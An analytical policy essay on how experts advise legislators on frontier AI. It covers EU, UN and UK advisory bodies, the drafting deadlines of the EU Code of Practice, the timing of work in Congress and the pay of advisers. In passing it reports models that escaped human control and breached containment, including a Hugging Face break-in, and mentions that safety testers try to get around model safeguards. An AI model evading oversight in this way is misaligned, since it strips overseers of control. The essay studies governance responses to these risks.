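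The panel's work became urgent after the summer's incidents. On 9 October it held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, about models that had escaped human control. It also discussed recursive self-improvement and whether people can still monitor what advanced models do.

The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office asked the companies to list every case in which a model had breached containment. It also asked whether the EU had been affected and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security.

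This is a concrete contribution to enforcement within six months of the appointments. But the AI Office was already investigating and the incidents were public, so the episode doesn't show whether the panel can spot a danger officials have missed. The Commission's report on the panel's first in-person meeting, on 23 November, mentions no qualified alert. Members spent that afternoon defining their first projects, on model evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control.

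The chair had presented the panel's work to member states a few days earlier, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). He and his vice-chair also spoke to the Advisory Forum that week, but neither occasion involved the European Parliament.

### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report summarises research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how developers can reduce them. Governments attending the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, commissioned it in November 2023. Bengio chairs it, and the UK's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. An interim version appeared in May 2024, followed by full reports in January 2025 and February 2026.

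Researchers write the AI report under Bengio's direction. Senior scientific advisers, outside reviewers and an advisory panel comment on drafts. About 30 governments, the EU, the UN and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) nominate the panel's members. The writers and the chair have the final say, so a government can object to a sentence but cannot remove it. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The AI report's method is faster and gives scientists more freedom, but it commits governments less firmly to the wording, and they can more easily ignore the result.

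The report makes no policy recommendations. Its participants include governments with very different views on regulation, and they can use the same summary of the evidence without agreeing on a law. The choice between possible rules also depends on values, such as how much innovation a country would give up for a smaller chance of disaster. For a similar reason, the Office of Technology Assessment described options to Congress without choosing one.

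A legislator still needs someone to turn the evidence into bill text. California's working group drew on the 2025 report but left the details to legislators, so the report's writers had no control over what went into S.B. 53.

A long annual report can quickly go out of date in such a fast-moving field. OpenAI announced results for its o3 model after the writers had finished the 2025 edition, and Bengio had to describe them in a separate note at the front. The team therefore published two shorter "key updates" in October and November 2025. The first covered new capabilities and what they meant for risks, and the second covered safeguards and risk management. A short update can cover only part of the subject, but a legislator is more likely to have time to read it.

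### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The panel has 40 members from 37 countries, who serve three-year terms, and its co-chairs are Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. It published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, in time for a meeting of governments in Geneva the following week. A fuller report should follow in 2027, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*.

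The UN report covers much more than frontier safety. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists the report's seven areas, which include the economy, human rights, culture and children's safety. This breadth suits the UN's 193 member states, many of which buy AI systems but do not build them. It is less useful to a legislator who wants to know how to define a frontier model.

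Ressa explained in The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) that the panel included a finding only if it had broad scientific support. This will make the findings hard for governments to dismiss. But the rule favours older, better-tested evidence, while much of the argument about frontier models concerns results that are a few months old and that experts still dispute.

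Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* describes the panel's role as scientific rather than regulatory, but the panel's report comes closer to recommending policy than the International AI Safety Report does. In it, the panel urges governments to cooperate and invest in technical expertise, and calls for stronger independent evaluation and common standards. These proposals are general enough for governments that disagree about regulation to accept.

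### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK government founded its institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It employs its own researchers and engineers, so it can produce new evidence when existing studies do not answer a question. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has a similar role in Washington.

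The institute's staff choose a risk and design tasks to test for it. For cyberattacks, they might build a simulated company network and give a model the tools to break into it. They compare the model's results with those of earlier models or human specialists. They also try to get around the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests. Developers often let them test a model before its release. In 2024, for instance, the institute and its American counterpart tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in this way and published their results.

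Repeating such tests lets the institute measure trends. In December 2025 it reported that models could complete about half of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, compared with about a tenth in early 2024. A legislator could use such figures to judge whether a bill's safeguards would take effect too late. The figures do not measure how much damage real attackers will do, because a real target may have better defences than a test network and staff who notice an intruder.

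The institute depends on developers' consent for access to their models. It has no legal power to demand a model or block a release, and a company unhappy with its treatment could stop cooperating. The institute can gain trust by keeping some findings confidential, particularly those that would help an attacker, but legislators then see only part of the evidence.

Ministers can receive results through the department before the public does. Members of Parliament rely mostly on published reports, written questions to ministers, and committee hearings. Civil servants give evidence to parliamentary committees on behalf of their minister, so a committee can ask the institute's staff what a test found but should not expect them to criticise the government's plans in public. A published evaluation doesn't show what staff told ministers privately, or whether the advice changed a decision.

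### How the bodies compare

| Body | Who asks | Who answers | Access to models | Speed | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific Panel | AI Office, national authorities, or its own members | 60 experts, as individuals | Documents through the AI Office; the Commission may appoint members to evaluate a model | No fixed time for writing an alert; two weeks for the AI Office's decision | Opinions, without confidential material |
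| Advisory Forum | Commission and AI Board | 174 members, mostly representing organisations | None | At least two meetings a year | A yearly report on its activities |
| International AI Safety Report | Governments, through a standing request | Researchers led by Bengio | None of its own | Yearly, with shorter updates | Yes |
| UN panel | UN member states, through a standing request | 40 experts, as individuals | None of its own | Preliminary report in 2026, full report due in 2027 | Yes |
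| UK AI Security Institute | UK government, or its own staff | Its own technical staff | Direct, if developers agree | Can report before a model's release | Partly |

Most governments have nothing like the UK institute. The UN panel found that most countries, including rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models. Their legislators depend on summaries of tests that others ran, often the developers. Summary writers can compare those tests and point out weaknesses, but they cannot repeat a test on a model they have no access to.

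## How fast must advice come, and what does haste cost?

Even an excellent yearly report can come out after legislators have voted. The EU's Code is the best-documented case of experts drafting frontier AI rules to a legal deadline, because the Commission announced each draft and the closing date for comments on it. Those dates show which stages were short of time and who had too little of it.

### The Code's calendar

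The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the Code, nine months later. A public consultation ran until 18 September, and the opening plenary took place on 30 September. Oliver and colleagues date the start of their work to October, which left the experts about seven months.

| Version | Published | Comments due | Comment window | From that deadline to the next version |
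|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November | 14 days | 21 days |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 27 days | 55 days |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March | 19 days | 102 days |
| Final Code | 10 July 2025 | – | – | – |

The comment periods were even shorter when counted in working days. The first had ten and closed at noon on the last. The second, for a text almost twice as long, had only about sixteen because it ran over Christmas and New Year. The third had thirteen and ended on a Sunday. An association that must consult its members before commenting could spend most of ten working days on that consultation alone.

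The European Commission scheduled the working groups' discussions of the second draft for 13 to 17 January. The governance and copyright groups met on the last two days, after the deadline for written comments, so their members had to write before they could question the chairs about the new text.

The chairs were short of time too. After the first window closed, they had three weeks to read 354 submissions, about 17 a day including weekends, and publish a new draft. The third draft, planned for the week of 17 February, appeared about three weeks late. The European Commission still expected a final version in May when it announced that draft in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), but the Code came out on 10 July, 69 days after the legal deadline.

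Most of that delay came after the last comment window had closed. The chairs published no new draft between March and July, so most participants could not use the extra weeks to check revised wording, though people with direct access to the chairs could. Peukert, for example, discussed the final version with three governments in late June.

### What the chairs left undone

In the first draft, Oliver and colleagues gave three reasons for its lack of detail. They wanted agreement on the structure first, they planned to settle the details last so they would be current, and there had been "insufficient time" to prepare detailed proposals properly. Only the third is about haste. The draft had few indicators for judging whether a developer had kept a commitment, and no section on how the Code would be reviewed.

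Five weeks later, the second draft had some sample indicators, which the chairs called preliminary, but still no review section. In the text that the European Commission published, the chairs again blamed a lack of time. They warned participants that new wording might not survive, and that old wording might be unchanged only because they had not got to it yet. They had also focused on individual commitments rather than on making the parts fit together. A participant whose suggestion was missing from the second draft therefore couldn't tell whether the chairs had rejected it, and had good reason to send it again.

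The chairs also based the second draft on the assumption that only a few models, from a few developers, would pose systemic risk. They said they might have to change the text significantly if this was wrong, and they expected the AI Office to clarify the point. In March 2025, the Office was still promising guidance on basic questions, such as what counts as a general-purpose model and when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on duties of its own. It published that guidance eight days after the final Code. Some companies must have commented on three drafts without being sure that the rules would apply to them. Longer comment windows would not have solved this, because the drafts came before the guidance.

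Member states had a similar problem. Their steering group on general-purpose AI first met on 27 November 2024, the day before comments on the first draft closed. The Commission planned its workshop on the second draft for the week of 27 January, well after the deadline for written comments. Peukert adds that no national authority was operating before the drafting ended. The Act did not require governments to designate those authorities until August 2025, three months after the Code was due. National officials would therefore have struggled to keep up with the drafting.

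### Sitting days and elections

Congress sets few legal deadlines for AI rules, and its time limits come mostly from recesses and elections. When members returned on 14 September 2026, the House had four legislative days left before members left to campaign for the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. Senators were working on a bipartisan bill to make companies test for catastrophic dangers and report them, but had published no text. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reports that some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until safeguards had passed. Johnson had already argued that an emergency session would make the US lose the race with China.

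Senator John Kennedy said an AI bill "would be impossible" before the elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). He thought it would probably also be impossible in the lame duck, the weeks between an election and the start of the new Congress. An expert first called by a congressional office in mid-September could perhaps have corrected a definition in the days available, but could hardly have helped design a system of audits.

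A recess gives time mainly to advisers who already have something to offer. On 16 October, with Congress away, Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft bill among lawmakers. According to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, the draft would let the government, with a judge's agreement, block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Congressional offices returned in November to a finished text from a developer. Even so, by early December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus in Congress on the core ideas for a law.

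Bills can also move faster than their reviewers, so a careful review of a long draft can easily be finished just as the draft becomes obsolete. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) dates the release of the draft Great American AI Act to 4 June 2026, 49 days before the FRONTIER Act's introduction. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the new bill, calls this fast for Congress on any subject. Its author had published an assessment of the 269-page draft only two days before.

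### Eight days to comment on S.B. 53

Senator Scott Wiener expanded California's S.B. 53 eight days before the Assembly's privacy committee heard it on 16 July 2025, which left little time for comments. Bennett reproduces letters that two business groups wrote in those eight days.

The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology associations called their letter "only our initial views" because the amendments were so complex. They still argued in it that the bill should cover dangerous models rather than large developers, and quoted the governor's working group on the weaknesses of computing thresholds. They could do this in eight days because the working group's report was already three weeks old, and because they had made the same argument against S.B. 1047 the year before.

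The Chamber of Progress also had an old position to draw on, but its letter misdescribed the bill. It attacked the bill for using a threshold of $100 million in computing costs, whereas the July text defined large developers by the number of operations used in training. The group may have taken the objection from an earlier version of the bill or from S.B. 1047, which did have a cost test. Haste is a plausible explanation for the mistake, though the letter alone cannot prove it.

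The committee's own analysis also contains a mistake. In one passage, Bennett gives the threshold in operations *per second*, which measures a computer's speed, but the bill counts the total operations used to train a model. The bill's wording was correct, so the mistake had no legal effect, but almost any AI researcher would have spotted it in a few minutes.

Both groups were also responding to the 8 July text while the committee prepared its own amendments, so their advice was one version behind. This did limited damage here, because opponents still won several cuts before the final votes. An eight-day turnaround is much riskier when there is no later round of amendments.

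### How experts produce advice quickly

The simplest way to save time is to narrow the question. Judging whether a bill is good could take months, but checking whether its revenue test would exempt a well-funded company that sells nothing takes an hour and may matter more to the drafter. Narrow questions also make the Government Accountability Office's 24-hour consultations possible. The adviser should say which questions the short answer leaves out, or an office may treat a comment on one clause as approval of the whole bill.

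Analysis prepared in advance saves the most work. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares the Great American AI Act with state frontier laws. An organisation that already follows those laws only has to read the new text and note the differences. The main danger, as the Chamber of Progress letter shows, is that a prepared point may no longer match the bill. Checking every objection against the current section numbers takes little time and would catch most such errors.

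If the office needs to know what research has found, the adviser can do a rapid review. In a full systematic review, researchers search several databases, have two people screen each study, and assess every study's quality, which often takes a year or more. A rapid review follows the same basic steps but shortens some, for instance by searching one database or having one person screen each study.

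Marshall and colleagues tested such shortcuts in a 2019 paper, *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews*. They recalculated the results of 2,512 medical reviews as if the reviewers had worked faster. Searching only PubMed, the main medical database, changed the estimated effect of a treatment by at least 20 percent in about a tenth of the reviews. Some harsher shortcuts were much worse, and one left over 40 percent of the reviews with no data. A legislator deciding which questions to ask at a hearing could probably accept a one-in-ten chance of a large error, but that risk is high for a number that will go into a statute.

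These figures probably overstate the reliability of rapid reviews of frontier AI. Medical trials often measure the same outcome in similar ways, so missing one study only changes an average. Studies of AI models use different tests on different models, and many important results appear only in developers' own documents, so a quick search could miss the only relevant experiment.

Advisers can make fast work safer by stating how confident they are in each claim and separating what the text plainly says from what they estimate. The June draft's wording clearly exempted companies with little revenue, whereas the number of companies in the FRONTIER Act's top tier is an estimate that depends on their spending. Advisers can also state which changes would alter their advice. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, advised against passing the Great American AI Act as drafted, but called a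 similar bill with narrower pre-emption and somewhat stronger federal powers "an excellent first step". An office could act on that advice at once, and could also tell when a later version had met the conditions.

The last step is to correct mistakes, which requires a record of who received the advice. In May 2020, The Lancet published a study linking hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, to harm in COVID-19 patients. The World Health Organization suspended part of a trial within days. By early June, three of its authors had retracted the study because they could not verify its data, and the trial had resumed. The correction was quick because the study was public and thousands of scientists were reading it. People who did not attend a private briefing cannot correct a claim made there, so the adviser has to do it.

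### What speed did to research in the pandemic

Researchers also measured how haste affected research during the pandemic. *Methodological quality of COVID-19 clinical research* (Jung et al., 2021) compared 686 early COVID-19 papers with earlier papers from the same journals. Journals accepted the COVID-19 papers after a median of 13 days, compared with 110 days for the others. The COVID-19 papers had lower quality scores for every type of study.

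Faster review may not have caused the lower quality. Doctors were studying a new disease in overcrowded hospitals, and their work might have been weaker even with four months of review. But even a careful adviser who relied on those papers would have repeated their faults. The same is true of frontier AI, where a legislator may hear about a result within days of its release, before any independent group has repeated the test. If the underlying study was rushed, giving the adviser more time does not help much, and asking who has replicated the study is usually more useful.

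### Acting before the evidence is complete

The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Measures based on limited evidence may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if policymakers wait for better evidence, a sudden jump in capabilities could leave society unprepared or make it too late to reduce the risk.

Bennett used the dilemma to frame the analysis of S.B. 53, and some evidence in that analysis shows why the dilemma is hard to escape. In a classroom exercise at MIT, students without specialist training used chatbots to research how to make a pandemic pathogen. Within an hour, the chatbots suggested four candidates and described how to make them. This is alarming, but the exercise had no comparison group using an ordinary search engine, so it can't show how much the chatbots added. California's working group had advised legislators to focus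 on that added risk. A proper comparison takes money, safe laboratories and time, and the models may have changed before it is finished.

The Chamber of Progress wanted legislators to wait. It objected that developers could be investigated for what a model "might enable rather than what it has demonstrably done", and that planning for speculative harms would take resources away from real ones. Bennett answered that accountability should not have to wait for a catastrophe.

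Two papers from 2025 give more careful versions of these positions. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell accept that evidence is irreplaceable but argue that too high a standard of evidence leads lawmakers to systematically neglect some risks. Like the California report, they cite tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which tried to delay regulation by demanding more evidence. They propose that regulation first aim to discover and study risks, and they list 15 goals for doing so.

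Bommasani and 19 co-authors defend basing policy on evidence in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in Science. They also want policy to speed up the production of evidence, rather than have governments simply wait for it. Several of them had written or led the California report, so the article does not independently confirm that report's approach.

The two papers are closer than their titles suggest. Both support rules that generate evidence, such as disclosure and protection for outside researchers. They differ more in which mistake they emphasise. Casper and colleagues worry that demanding proof will protect companies from regulation, while Bommasani and colleagues worry more that hype will lead to bad rules.

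"Evidence-based" is a useful standard for a bill only if the person demanding evidence says what would be enough and who could supply it. A developer that holds the only test results cannot reasonably oppose a disclosure rule by arguing that outsiders have not proved the danger. The standard should also depend on how much harm a mistake would do. If an incident-reporting rule proves unnecessary, companies will have wasted some staff time, and the legislature can repeal it. A ban on releasing a model could deprive people of a valuable product, so it needs stronger evidence, unless the harm the model might do is very large and irreversible.

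This reasoning favours acting early on disclosure and reporting, but collecting evidence can become a substitute for making decisions. A legislature could receive incident reports for years without agreeing on how many would justify stricter rules. An expert who recommends a reporting law can reduce this risk by proposing in advance which findings should trigger the next step.

Part of the evidence has already changed. In July 2025, the only examples Bennett could cite of models evading human control came from research settings, and Bennett noted that experts disagreed about the risk. The Hugging Face break-in a year later provided a real case for any legislator who had wanted one before acting, but by then Hugging Face had been harmed.

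### Hurried law and late law

Peukert ends his account of the Code by warning that "haste is never conducive to good law". He thinks the rush to regulate after ChatGPT contributed to the ambiguities in the AI Act's provisions on codes. Online meetings at short notice, across several time zones, then made it possible to draft the Code itself quickly.

The Act's unclear rule on approving a code supports Peukert's point about ambiguity, and the EU took almost two years to rewrite that rule. But he also credits the deadline with getting the Code finished, signed and approved just before the duties began. Developers had only 23 days between the final text and those duties. If the Code had been another month late, they would have had legal duties without any agreed way to show they were meeting them.

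Another risk of late rules is that officials may act without them. AFP reports that the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026, when Congress had passed no federal AI law. The Institute for Law & AI argued that month for handling such national security risks in a "transparent, legally sound, and democratically legitimate way". A statute written in advance can specify who decides, on what evidence, and how a company may appeal. Officials improvising in an emergency are likely to settle those questions less carefully than even a hurried legislature would.

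Some advocates want to slow AI development rather than pass laws faster. Phil Aroneanu directs Irreplaceable, a group that launched a campaign in December 2026 to halt all frontier development. He told AP that a pause would give Congress enough time to write high-quality legislation. A pause would make it easier for experts to advise legislators, because the models would stop changing while researchers tested them. But a binding pause would require a law or an agreement among governments, and President Trump opposes anything that might hinder the industry. Congress also seems to have made poor use of the time it had, since Klobuchar and Thune's safety bill is still unfinished after three years.

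A time limit written into the law is a more modest answer. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws for only three years, so Congress would have had to reconsider that choice with newer evidence. Expiry dates make a hurried mistake easier to undo, but they can also end a good rule if Congress is too busy or divided to renew it. They are better suited to provisions that could do lasting damage if wrong, such as pre-emption, than to incident reporting, which becomes more useful as records build up.

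## Who pays for the advice, and who bears the workload?

The thirteen expert chairs who wrote the EU's Code under such time pressure were unpaid, as Peukert, who served from September 2024 to July 2025, confirms in his article. The work also took longer than they had agreed to. *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice took place*, a Commission notice reposted by Sharing4Good, gives the planned period as October 2024 to April 2025. The delay extended the work from seven months to about ten.

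The European Commission pays some outside experts. Its *Expert Model Contract* (2024) has a paid form and a "zero fee" form, and the Commission was already using it when the AI Office advertised for chairs. Officials therefore had a standard way to pay people for similar work, though they may have had legal or budgetary reasons not to offer the paid form for this role.

### A rough estimate of the reading

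Peukert does not say how many hours he worked, but the number of submissions allows a rough estimate of the reading time. If the working groups divide the responses to the first consultation so that one expert reads each, and each takes 15 minutes, the 427 responses take about 107 hours in total, or 13 eight-hour days. The experts had at most 57 days for this, from the close of the consultation to the first draft. Twelve of those days passed before the opening plenary.

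The table applies the same assumptions to later submissions. The last row is the Commission's total for the whole process and may include the rows above it.

| Material | Number | Total reading time | Share for each of 13 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses to the first consultation | 427 | 107 hours | 8 hours |
| Submissions on the first draft | 354 | 89 hours | 7 hours |
| All written submissions | Over 1,600 | Over 400 hours | Over 31 hours |

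The fifteen-minute average is a guess. Some responses may have taken two minutes and others an hour, and AI Office staff may have summarised some of them for the chairs. If the true average was half an hour, every figure in the last two columns would double.

Each expert's reading load seems manageable, at one day, because each reads only a thirteenth of the material. If each of the four working groups had read every response to the first consultation, the total would have been 427 hours, or 53 working days. But with the reading divided, a cybersecurity expert might never see a company's comment on documentation that affects the security rules. A coordinating chair might have caught such connections, but the AI Office never appointed one.

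The estimate also leaves out the drafting itself, the legal checks and the meetings. Peukert's university lists 34 meetings and talks over about eight months, roughly one a week, in addition to the plenaries and workshops. If each of the 13 experts spent one day a week on the Code for 40 weeks, they gave the Commission 520 days of free work. They could easily have worked more than that, particularly those who wrote most of the text.

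### What the Scientific Panel pays for

Members of the EU's Scientific Panel can earn fees only as rapporteurs or contributors on tasks that the AI Office requests. In its regulation, the European Commission promises "adequate remuneration" under its existing rules but sets no daily rate or limit on paid days. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) gives no figure either.

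The panel may use a different rate, but the nearest guide is what the Commission pays experts it hires through its funding portal, mostly to evaluate proposals and monitor projects. The EU Funding & Tenders Portal's *Contracts* lists a fee of €450 a day for work that includes travel, or €225 for half a day. Each contract caps the total fee, and there are separate allowances of €168 a night for accommodation and €113 a day for meals and local transport. At €450 a day, the 520 days estimated above would have cost €234,000, a small sum for rules that affect the world's largest AI companies.

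Most of the panel's routine work appears to be unpaid. The European Commission expects members to prepare for and attend meetings and to comment on documents. It reimburses their travel, and their living costs where the secretariat considers this appropriate, as far as the budget allows. It does not say whether anyone received a fee for helping with the AI Office's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic.

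Under the payment rule, members can earn a fee for answering the Office's questions, but apparently not for starting a qualified alert on their own initiative to warn it about a danger it has overlooked. If the 31 members needed for a majority each spent a day checking the evidence, their unpaid work would be worth about €14,000 at the portal's rate, not counting the time their colleagues spent writing the alert.

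The Commission has been more generous to other scientific advisers. Under the rules for an earlier system of scientific committees, members received €385 per meeting day, and rapporteurs received a separate payment based on the difficulty of the opinion and the amount of evidence they had to read. A similar rule for the Scientific Panel would pay members for preparing an alert as well as for answering the AI Office.

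### Who pays in practice

When a public body doesn't pay an adviser, someone else usually covers the adviser's living costs, often a university. According to the European Commission, most members of the Scientific Panel work in academia, and the rest work for organisations linked to the public sector, independent research groups or civil society. A university that lets a professor advise the EU loses some teaching or research time. A fee doesn't necessarily make up for this, because the Commission's standard expert contract is with the individual. The expert must get the employer's permission if the employer requires it.

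Everyone who contributed to California's report was affiliated with a university or think tank, so their salaries probably covered much of the work. It isn't clear from the affiliations whether the state or a donor paid anything extra.

Congressional witnesses are not normally paid to testify. Committees can cover their travel and daily expenses, but preparing written testimony may take days, and answering members' follow-up questions takes more time. The Republicans' three witnesses on pre-emption came from think tanks and a university. An independent researcher could give the same testimony but would have to prepare it unpaid.

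Donors fund many of the non-profit groups that advise legislators and some of the fellows who work in congressional offices, but money for direct work on bills can be hard to find. In 2025, the Center for AI Policy sought between $50,000 and $400,000 through Manifund, a platform that passes donations on to projects, because its usual donors had declined to keep funding it. The Center estimated that only about 40 percent of its work was suitable for an ordinary American charity, since US tax law limits how much charities may lobby. A foundation can more easily pay for a report on AI risk than for someone to persuade a senator's office to change a bill.

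The Center's director, Jason Green-Lowe, argued that donors concerned about AI safety spent too much on research and too little on advocacy, though he had an interest in that conclusion. Some readers of the appeal suspected that large donors had good reasons for refusing that they would not explain in public, and the Center reported that some donors had heard poor opinions of it from third parties. Its troubles are therefore weak evidence of a general shortage of money, but they do show how precarious such advice can be. One reader was unwilling to give alone because a donation is worth much more if the organisation survives, since its relationships in Washington take years to build.

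Companies have far more to spend. Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million on federal lobbying in 2025, Google spent $16.5 million and Meta $26 million, according to Transformer. Google's and Meta's totals cover many subjects besides AI. Meta's total is 65 times the most that the Center hoped to raise. Green-Lowe guessed that the true cost of lobbying is at least three times the published figures, which leave out support staff, think tanks and media campaigns. A company can also pay an engineer a normal salary to explain a technical clause, while an academic who does the same takes time away from other work.

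Governments can hire experts directly if they are willing to pay more than usual. The UK exempted its AI Security Institute from the normal limits on civil service pay. The institute's parent department also runs fellowships that bring people from industry into government for a year. Advising is the expert's job under these arrangements, so they do not have to fit it around other work.

Congress has mostly relied on outsiders to fund its technical help. Kevin Kosar thinks privately funded fellowships do some good, especially if fellows stay in government. But speaking to Transformer, he asked why Congress depends on the private sector for expertise when it "can just hire it itself". Part of his answer is that voters often think Congress already has too many staff, so few politicians will argue for more. Congress could not match a large developer's salary and shares, but it could still attract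 people who want to work in government and can live on a smaller salary, though not without one.

### Who can afford to take part

Giving unpaid advice is easier for people with secure jobs and some control over their time. A tenured professor may be able to postpone a research project, but a researcher on a two-year contract needs publications to get the next job, and a freelancer loses income for every day spent on a draft law. Someone with young children may be unable to do the work in the evenings. An open call for volunteers can therefore still attract mainly senior people from well-funded institutions.

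The periods for commenting on the Code's drafts were short. A large company can divide a draft among its lawyers, engineers and lobbyists, while one person at a small charity may have to read all of it and keep track of other laws too.

The published totals suggest that most participants did not comment on every draft. Gil Gasiola's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) counts more than 1,400 stakeholders, so the 1,600 or so written submissions average about 1.1 per stakeholder. If everyone had commented on all three drafts, there would have been at least 4,200 submissions, so many participants must have written once or not at all.

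This doesn't prove that small organisations dropped out. Some participants may have joined only to stay informed, and others may have commented at meetings or signed a joint submission. A large company can also lose interest if a draft already suits it. Finding out would require comparing who wrote in each round, by type and size of organisation, and asking those who stopped why they did. Without that evidence, we can reasonably suspect that lack of staff was one cause, but we can't say how important it was.

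The Commission has compensated small organisations before. Members of one of its expert groups on business policy worked without pay, but those employed by small or medium-sized companies could receive €500 a day, for up to ten days a year, to cover preparation and time away from the business. Extending this allowance to charities and independent researchers who comment on frontier AI rules would cost at most €5,000 a year for each. That might pay for someone to read a draft properly, though it would not let a charity compete with Meta.

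### What the work displaces

A researcher who spends one day a week advising on a law for 40 weeks loses about two months of research time. This matters more in AI safety than in an older field because the same small group of people does much of the research that legislators need. The Scientific Panel's model testers have less time to test models when they comment on the panel's documents, though the panel's advice may be worth the lost time.

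Yoshua Bengio's commitments are an extreme case. He led the first full International AI Safety Report while chairing one of the Code's working groups, and has since led a second edition and joined both the UN and EU panels. He has a large team for the safety report, but members of the EU panel may not delegate their responsibilities. Governments plainly value his judgement, but by asking him so often, they get less of his time for each question and fewer opinions from others who could do the work.

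Britain relied on a similar arrangement during the COVID-19 pandemic. Academics on its Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies and related groups advised the government without a fee, while their universities kept paying their salaries. Some helped produce weekly estimates of the epidemic's spread for many months. The arrangement gave ministers expertise quickly, but it depended on universities accepting delays to ordinary research.

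The comparison with AI is imperfect because many laboratories had closed in 2020, and infectious disease researchers were often studying the same questions ministers were asking. An AI researcher commenting on a definition of "provider" may learn nothing useful for research, and advising on frontier rules has no obvious end date after which advisers can return to their normal work. Peukert's article is the fullest first-hand account from one of the Code's authors, but it describes the procedure and not what he gave up to take part. Advisory bodies could easily fill this gap by asking members to record their hours and publishing the totals.

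### Unpaid work and independence

The best argument for unpaid advice is that advisers with no fee to lose are freer to disagree with the body they advise. The AI Office selected the Code's chairs and openly disagreed with them about where to define systemic risk. If it had also paid them every month, they would have had another reason to give way. Unpaid roles may also discourage applicants who mainly want the income, although €450 a day is unlikely to attract many people who could work for a frontier developer.

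An adviser whom the legislature or agency does not pay still gets an income from a university, donor or company, which may have an interest in the rules. That funder may or may not influence the advice, but refusing to pay advisers does nothing to prevent it. It also excludes people without a backer, some of whom would have fewer ties to the industry than those who can afford to volunteer.

Publicly paid advisers can still be independent. Judges receive a fixed salary whichever side wins, and an advisory body can likewise set its fees in advance and pay members who disagree with it. The Scientific Panel's current rule protects independence less well. The AI Office decides which tasks to request, and the Commission chooses who carries them out, so a member who annoyed officials could in principle receive less paid work. There is no sign that this has happened, but a flat fee for every member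 would remove the risk. Paying all 60 members for ten days a year would cost €270,000 at the portal's rate, and members could spend those days on meetings, requested tasks or alerts of their own.

Small requests can reasonably remain unpaid. A researcher doesn't need a contract to spend an hour answering a staffer's question, or to write a memo like those Alex Bores requested for New York's bill. Drafting a law or a code over ten months is a job, and the argument for treating it as voluntary work is much weaker. Paying the adviser's employer for the lost time would help small organisations most, because they could then hire someone to do the adviser's usual work.

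## When do experts advise beyond their competence?

Paying advisers would widen the choice of experts, but a legislator could still ask the wrong one. Frontier AI bills raise questions in computer science, law, economics and several other fields, and hardly anyone knows them all. When experts judge questions in a field where they lack expertise, philosophers call it epistemic trespassing. It often happens gradually, and both the expert and the legislator may fail to notice.

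### From a fact to a recommendation

Suppose a senator asks a machine-learning researcher who has tested a new model whether it can help criminals break into computer networks. The researcher can answer from evidence. If the senator then asks whether the risk is acceptable, the researcher also needs to know how many criminals are likely to use the model, how much damage they would do and what everyone else would lose without it. Even with that knowledge, the answer depends on a value judgment about how much harm to tolerate for a given benefit. If the senator asks what the law should say, the researcher also needs to know about existing statutes, enforcement and how companies respond to rules.

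All of this can happen in two minutes, and the researcher may sound just as confident at the end as at the start. The senator may have nobody else in the room to ask, and the researcher may keep answering because repeatedly declining questions can seem unhelpful.

Some members ask experts what they feel or believe rather than what the facts are. At the House subcommittee's roundtable in April 2026, Representative Eli Crane asked whether anyone on the panel would "feel or believe" that the AI race might be leading to humanity's own destruction, according to Rep. Dave Min's office. One panellist replied that he didn't think AI was going to kill us. He didn't need expertise to answer that question, but a member would have been wrong to treat his reply as a research finding.

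### Who can answer what about a threshold

A training-computation threshold looks like a purely technical provision. For a standard language model, a computer scientist can estimate the number of operations with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the learned numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it trains on. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but below the 10²⁶ used in California and New York.

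A computer scientist can also estimate how quickly the threshold will go out of date. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues found that the computing needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that trend continued for two years after a legislature set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, a developer could match the performance of a model at the threshold with about an eighth of the operations, and the law would not cover the new model.

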